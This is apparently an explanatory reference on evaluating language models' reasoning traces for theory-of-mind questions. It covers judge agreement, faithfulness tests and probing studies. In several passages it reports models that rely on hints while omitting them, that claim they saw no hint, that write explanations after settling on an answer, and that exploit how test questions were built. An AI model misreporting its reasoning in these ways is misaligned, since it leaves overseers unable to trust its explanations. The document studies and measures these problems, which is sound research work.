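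A higher level is also not always better. In the symmetric game, a player can find the expected word using the lowest level of reasoning, by noticing that "stitches" fits both professions. Rocca and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the levels mainly as a description of how models reason.

A trace can use mental-state vocabulary while relying mostly on another kind of reasoning, as in one of Gemini's printed traces from the counselling questions. The trace covers all six parts of the profile, so it should earn full marks for coverage. But the model also writes that in datasets like this one, the profile usually describes the correct conversation, and that the stated belief "almost directly mirrors" the client's reply in one option. This strategy can work well on a test, but it involves working out how the researchers wrote the questions more than how the client thinks.

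To find out what a judge rewards, the evaluator can edit traces whose quality is already known:

- Adding irrelevant sentences about feelings and intentions shouldn't raise the score.
- Shortening the wording without removing any claims shouldn't lower it.
- Changing "Bob left before Alice moved the ball" to "Bob watched Alice move the ball" should lower it, even if the conclusion stays the same.

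### Readable, correct and persuasive traces

A reasoning trace is readable if it is easy to follow, correct if the story supports its claims and the conclusion follows from them, and persuasive if it leads the reader to accept the conclusion. "Bob gone before move, so box" is correct but not very readable. ChatGPT's explanation that Natalie did not witness the move was readable but false, because she had never left the room. Either trace could persuade a reader who didn't check it against the story.

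In an experiment best understood as a test of persuasion, Yadav and colleagues gave two weaker models traces from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 as expert guidance on the counselling questions.

| Model receiving the trace | No trace | Gemini 3 Pro's traces | GPT-5's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 5.9% | 60% | 7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 6.6% | 49% | 12% |

They conclude that Gemini uses a precise method that other models can follow. But a weaker model that adopted whatever conclusion the trace suggested would score about 83% with Gemini's traces and 15% with GPT-5's, because that is how often those models were right. Hiding the option letters doesn't prevent this, since a trace can still describe the option it favours. The results could therefore mean only that both sets of traces were persuasive and that Gemini's favoured the right option more often.

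To separate persuasion from correctness, an evaluator would count how often the weaker model chooses the option that the trace favours, and report this separately for right and wrong options. Traces that are equally persuasive in both cases are poor guidance. Even a correct and persuasive trace may not have produced the original model's answer, and checking whether it did requires a different test (see the next section).

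### Measuring agreement with people

To validate a judge, people score a sample of traces using the same rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts. For example, a person and a judge might each read 200 traces and decide whether each one is coherent with the prompt.

| | Person: coherent | Person: incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: coherent | 145 | 15 |
| Judge: incoherent | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 traces, or 85%. But each of them calls 160 traces coherent, so they would often agree even if their verdicts were unrelated. They would both say "coherent" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "incoherent" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, which gives a chance agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

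κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With 200 traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.38 to 0.69. In the table, the judge found only 25 of the 40 traces that the person considered incoherent. A judge that called every trace coherent would find none of those 40 and still agree with the person on 80% of the traces, but its kappa would be 0.

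But kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the traces belong in one category. Yadav and colleagues therefore used Gwet's AC1 to measure agreement among the people who checked their questions. In the invented example, however, AC1 hardly distinguishes the real judge (0.78) from the judge that calls everything coherent (0.76). Publishing the full table lets readers see how many bad traces the judge missed. The sample should also include enough bad traces to measure this well, even if evaluators have to select more of them deliberately.

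A second person should score the same sample. If two careful people reach a kappa of only 0.55, a judge that reaches 0.53 is doing about as well as can be expected, and the rubric probably needs clearer definitions. If the two people reach 0.9, a kappa of 0.53 reflects a problem with the judge.

Overall agreement can still hide a bias towards one model. Suppose 100 of the 200 traces come from model A and 100 from model B, and the person calls 80 of each coherent. If the 15 incoherent traces the judge missed all come from A, and the 15 coherent ones it rejected all come from B, the judge would call 95 of A's traces coherent and only 65 of B's, although the person found no difference between the models. The table and kappa would not change. An evaluator who ranks models by their reasoning should therefore measure agreement separately for each one, especially when the judge is scoring its own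 traces.

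## Checking whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A model can correctly explain where Bob thinks the ball is, even if that explanation played no part in producing its answer. The model might recognise the Sally-Anne plot, settle on "box", and only then explain that Bob left before the ball was moved and so still believes it is in the box. This trace is unfaithful, although a judge would rightly give it full marks because every claim in it is true. It would mislead anyone who used it to predict how the model will answer when Bob stays in the room. A trace can also be wrong about what Bob knows and still show exactly why the model got a question wrong.

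Evaluators can't separate these cases by reading the trace or by using the correlations that Nickel and colleagues calculated between correct chains and correct answers. They have to change something and see what else changes. Two papers from 2023 introduced the main ways of doing this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that Miles Turpin and colleagues added a hint to the question and found that models often gave the answer it suggested without mentioning the hint in their traces. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the trace instead of the question.

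### Four tests on one trace

Suppose a model writes: "Bob saw Alice put the ball in the box. He doesn't know that she moved it. So he will look in the box." An evaluator can use four tests to check whether this reasoning produced the answer.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Result suggesting that the trace matters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief edit | Changes the second sentence to "He knows that she moved it to the basket" and has the model continue | The answer becomes "basket" | The model may notice the error and correct it |
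| Truncation | Stops the trace after the first sentence and asks for the answer | The answer changes | A model that could manage without the rest may still have used it |
| Irrelevant text | Replaces the whole trace with dots or unrelated sentences | The answer changes | Odd text may confuse the model |
| Misleading hint | Adds "A teacher thinks the answer is the basket" to the question | The trace mentions the hint when the hint changes the answer | A trace can omit the hint and still contain the steps that led to the answer |

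The edit should go in the middle of the trace. If the evaluator changed the last sentence to "So he will look in the basket", the model could just copy it, and the evaluator would learn nothing about the earlier steps.

Lanham and colleagues ran the first three tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight multiple-choice benchmarks, none of them about other minds. The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. With dots in place of the trace, the model was no more accurate than with no trace, so the extra computing time alone did not explain why writing a trace helped. Rewording the traces made little difference, so their exact wording probably didn't carry hidden information.

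A trace can affect answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, but the model's answers depended on the trace more there than in any other benchmark except algebra. So an evaluator can't use the accuracy gain from chain-of-thought prompting to estimate faithfulness.

### What a belief edit shows

Suppose a model correctly answers questions about 100 stories, each with a correct reasoning trace. In one copy of each trace, an evaluator changes what the character knows. In another copy, the evaluator makes a neutral edit in the same place, such as "He is unaware that she moved it". The model then continues from each edit. Its answer changes for 70 stories after the belief edit and for 10 after the neutral edit.

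The neutral edit keeps the meaning, so those ten changes must come from random variation or from the editing itself. About ten of the 70 changes probably have the same causes. The difference of 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, estimates how often the content of the sentence caused the change.

Only the belief edit contradicts the story, and any contradiction might disrupt a model's answer. To check for this, a third copy could contain a false but irrelevant statement, for example that Alice moved a red ball when the story says it was blue. A third container also helps. With only two, a model that changes its answer only because of the contradiction will usually answer "basket", just like one that follows the edit. If the edited sentence says that Bob heard the ball is in the drawer, an answer of "drawer" is much harder to attribute to disruption.

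The model may have used the trace even when its answer stayed the same, as it did in 30 cases. For example, it may have noticed the mistake and continued, "Wait, Bob had already left". The 60-point difference also doesn't show that the model needed the original sentence. Suppose the evaluator deletes that sentence and everything after it, and the model still answers 85 of the 100 stories correctly. Then a false statement about Bob's knowledge can often change the answer, but the model can usually get the answer without the true statement.

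An edited trace may also be unlike anything the model would write. A model that has just read that Bob left is unlikely to claim that he knows about the move, so the test shows how it handles an unusual situation. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, acknowledge this problem with their own edits, some of which insert a confident statement of the wrong answer. They argue that deployed models do encounter errors they didn't write, for instance in retrieved documents or reports from other AI agents. That is a good reason to run the test, but the result is then evidence about robustness as much as about ordinary reasoning. An evaluator could get closer to ordinary reasoning by asking the model the same question many times, finding a trace in which it made the mistake itself, and using that sentence as the edit.

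### Why harder questions give different results

Jia and Mu took reasoning traces from three small open-weight models, edited one step in each trace, removed everything after that step and had the model continue from there. They used only questions that the model had first answered correctly. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before editing | Wrong answers after an edit |
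|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

They conclude that traces mostly have little effect on the answer in easy tasks and more effect in hard ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites similar work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. If the pattern holds for theory of mind, belief edits should have little effect on answers about the plain story of Alice and Bob, which is now easy for strong models, and more effect on answers to fourth-order questions.

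Some of the wrong answers probably had other causes, because a model is more likely to get a hard question wrong regardless of the edit. Two annotators who read a sample judged that 40% of one group of wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard had not followed the edit. The kind of edit can matter too, although Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the explained variation to difficulty. On multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number or an operation produced wrong answers 64.5% of the time, compared with at most 24.2% for their verbal edits. An evaluator should therefore try several ways of changing Bob's belief.

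The third model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, generally followed the errors less often. Jia and Mu attribute this to training that taught it to check its work. It also seemed to correct errors explicitly more often, but this depends on what a model judge counts as a correction. With four versions of the judge's instructions, the share of Gemma's unaffected answers it classified as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The count of wrong answers is the safer measure because it doesn't depend on the judge's instructions.

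Jia and Mu go further and claim that on easy tasks the trace "carries no signal" because the model ignores it. This doesn't follow, because reasoning written after a model has settled on its answer can still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues point out. A model might work out internally that Bob missed the move, decide on "box", and then accurately write down why. A reader would learn from the explanation how the model reached its answer, even though editing the explanation wouldn't change that answer.

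### Hints that the trace leaves out

In the hint test, the evaluator asks each question with and without the hint and looks at the answers that changed. Suppose a model answers "box" for 100 stories, and 30 of those answers change to "basket" when the evaluator adds that a teacher thinks the answer is "basket". If six of the 30 traces mention the teacher, the acknowledgement rate is 20%. But if five of the 100 answers would change when the question is repeated without the hint, the hint caused only about 25 of the changes, and the rate is nearer 24%.

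According to Jia and Mu, Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models used a hint while writing that they saw none in the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates of acknowledgement for reasoning models, but its results depend on how the researchers detected acknowledgements. The rate was 69.7% with a model judge and 82.6% with a method based partly on matching patterns in the text. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

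*Lie to Me* also found that models sometimes acknowledged a hint in their thinking but left it out of the answer. If the developer hides the thinking, an outside evaluator will count these cases as failures to mention the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can affect the answer even if it omits the hint. Suppose the teacher's opinion leads the model to write, "Alice probably told Bob about the move, so he will look in the basket." The trace leaves out why the model assumed this, but the assumption may still have led to the answer "basket". The researchers test this by replacing the trace with three dots while keeping the hint. They score the trace 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 1 means that the trace affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. The trace would still be a poor guide to how the model answers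 without the teacher's opinion.

### Better answers and shorter traces

Training can also weaken the connection between trace and answer. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used reinforcement learning to train five Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions from two theory-of-mind datasets. The models gained two points for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one. They also gained one point for putting their reasoning and answer between the right markers and lost one for failing to, but they got no points for the quality of the reasoning.

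Lu and colleagues then tested the models on 600 fourth-order questions, although the HiToM-style part of the training had only gone up to third-order beliefs. For comparison, they trained the same models by supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers without traces. GPT-4.1 rated some of the traces from 0 to 1 for logical coherence and agreement with the story.

| Model size | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After training on answers alone | Trace quality before and after reinforcement learning |
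|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% | Not rated |
| 1.5B | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% | Not rated |
| 3B | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% | 0.423, 0.598 |
| 7B | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% | Not rated |
| 7B, long-context version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% | 0.515, 0.717 |

They report that reinforcement learning produced good reasoning in the larger models but a "reasoning collapse" in models of 3B or smaller. The ratings don't show a collapse, since the 3B model's score rose. They base the claim on shorter replies (the 1.5B model's shrank by 88.4% on HiToM) and on examples. The prompt used the words "reasoning process here" to mark where the reasoning should go. In one example, a fourth-order question, the 0.5B model wrote only those three words as its trace, then gave the same answer as the best 7B model.

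The rise in trace quality is uncertain too, because the judge saw the correct answers, as DialToM's judge did. After training, many more traces reached the right answer. If the judge gave those traces three extra points out of ten, that alone could produce both rises in the table.

If answers improve while traces really get worse, the improvement must come from something the traces don't describe. The copied prompt is almost an accidental version of the irrelevant-text test, since its three meaningless words contain no information about where anyone thinks the tomato is. The models trained on answers alone show the same thing on a larger scale. They may have learned a rule that fits how a program generated the stories, or they may track beliefs internally without writing them down.

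The 3B model also gives a real example of the problem this reference began with. Ava leaves while a pumpkin is in a basket, and Emily then moves it to a bottle. When asked where Emily thinks Ava will search, the model correctly answered "basket", but its trace included the false claim that the story doesn't mention anyone moving the pumpkin. Readers would expect the model to fail when asked where the pumpkin is now if they trusted the trace, but to succeed if they trusted the answer.

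Lu and colleagues also gave the traces to GPT-4o-mini. Traces from the long-context 7B model raised its accuracy on fourth-order questions from 30.5% to 91.8%, or to 77.3% when the concluding sentence was removed. The researchers see this as a sign of reusable reasoning. But in the trace they print, the correct location appears several times before the conclusion, so GPT-4o-mini may have copied it, as the weaker models given DialToM's traces may have done.

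### Reading a belief and changing it

With an open-weight model, researchers can use a probe to test whether Bob's belief can be read from the activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each word. For activations *x*, a simple probe calculates the probability σ(*xW* + *b*) that Bob believes a statement, where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit *W* and *b* on labelled stories and test the probe on new ones.

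To test whether the model also uses what the probe reads, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did both with BigToM's stories, including the one about Noor and the swapped milk. They gave Mistral 7B a story and a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". Probes on many of the model's attention heads (components that move information between words) could predict whether the statement was actually true. Probes on most heads were no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

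They then pushed the activations of the best heads in a chosen direction while the model answered. The "joint" direction is the one the probe associates with false statements that Noor believes. The table gives the model's accuracy on questions about what Noor believes.

| Model and intervention | Noor sees the swap | Noor doesn't see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
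| Mistral 7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B, direction for Noor's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B, joint direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 7B, joint direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Shifting Mistral's activations along the direction for Noor's belief did not improve its answers, although probes could read her belief from the activations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for the pitcher's true state was stronger than the signal for her belief. Shifting the activations along the joint direction nearly doubled the share of stories on which Mistral got both versions right, which is good evidence that Mistral uses something in those activations.

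DeepSeek's 27-point gain on false beliefs is misleading. The share of stories with both versions right rose by only one point, so the intervention mostly shifted the model's bias from the facts to the old belief. Before the intervention, DeepSeek was right only on the version in which Noor sees the swap for 36% of stories, and only on the other version for 10%. Afterwards, the figures were 25% and 36%.

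Jia and Mu found an even wider gap between predicting a model's behavior from its activations and changing that behavior. Their probes could predict whether Gemma would ignore an edited step, correct it or follow it, but none of their 11,556 attempts to push the activations along a single direction changed what it did. Probe scores can also mislead. One probe's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 75.0% when they kept the same activations but replaced labels that partly reflected the kind of edit.

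### How a model looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the whole process from story to answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The main experiments use Llama 3 70B, which answered 95.7% of such questions correctly, according to an earlier version of the paper.

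They propose that the model works in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the mark for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to find the matching entry and retrieves "second drink".
4. It uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

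The paper calls steps 3 and 4 lookbacks because the model retrieves information it stored before the question appeared.

The best evidence comes from copying activations between stories. In another story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the correct answer is the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last word of this story's prompt into the original story. If those activations held the word "tea", the model should answer "tea", and it did when they came from layers after 56. When they came from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. Few explanations would predict "beer" other than that these activations held something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

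A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The model appears to mark who can see whom in layers 10 to 23 and to retrieve information about the other character in layers 24 to 31, though Prakash and colleagues are less certain about exactly what it retrieves.

Each experiment uses 80 cases that the model answered correctly, so the results describe only how it succeeds on these stories. The stories are also simpler than Alice and Bob's because nobody changes a drink after pouring it, so a character either knows what a container holds or doesn't. In Alice and Bob's story, the ball moves, and the model has to retrieve its earlier location because Bob missed the move. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM, which includes false beliefs, and in two other models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B.

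### Belief tracking and general machinery

Matching Carla and the cup to the coffee may not be specific to reasoning about minds, since a model needs something similar to remember which key opens which door. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this by testing whether models reuse the same internal components for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, such as recognising irony. The paper calls such shared representations of mental states a social world model.

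Researchers borrowed a method from brain imaging to look for units that respond differently to stories about mental states than to similar stories without them, such as one about an outdated photograph. In 20 open-weight models, they zeroed these units, up to 1% of the total, and measured the drop in performance. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of units that barely distinguished the two kinds of story.

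Switching off the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on the statistical model's scale, only 0.06 more than in the comparison. If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for this kind of model, a language model with 70% accuracy would fall to about 64.5% with those units switched off and 65.9% in the comparison. Performance on pragmatic tasks fell by a similar amount, 0.30, which was 0.07 more than in the comparison. The credible intervals exclude zero, so the effect specific to these units is probably real, but it is very small.

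Tsvilodub and colleagues consider their results suggestive evidence for shared components. They also predicted that switching off the units would harm performance on pragmatic tasks more than on general language tests, but the data did not clearly support this. Switching off the units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where, about as much as it harmed theory of mind. The units may therefore support a general ability to keep track of information, which belief questions also require.

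### Comparing internal beliefs with written ones

None of these experiments checks whether the belief inside a model matches the belief in its trace. A limited search found no study that makes this comparison on the same theory-of-mind items. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) addresses the faithfulness of theory-of-mind traces in Llama 3 8B and calls the area relatively unexplored. But it uses a model judge to compare traces from two prompting methods, and the judge's comparison can't show what caused an answer.

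The closest work concerns other kinds of reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when nine open-weight models settle on an answer internally with when their traces state it. The two often differ, usually because the model settles first and keeps writing. The measure captures only when the model settles, so it can't establish whether the later sentences are false.

In the Alice and Bob story, the evaluator could train a probe on other stories to detect what one character believes about another's belief, then apply it while the model writes its trace. Suppose the model writes that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket, but the probe's output is "box". Either the trace misreports the model's internal belief or the probe is wrong. The evaluator could then push the internal belief towards "basket" and ask what Bob expects Alice to do when he sends her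 for the ball. If the answer changes, it depended on the internal belief. If it stays the same, the model may still have used that belief, because another route may have led to the same answer. Jia and Mu cite work from 2024 that found models taking a shortcut and following the written steps in parallel.
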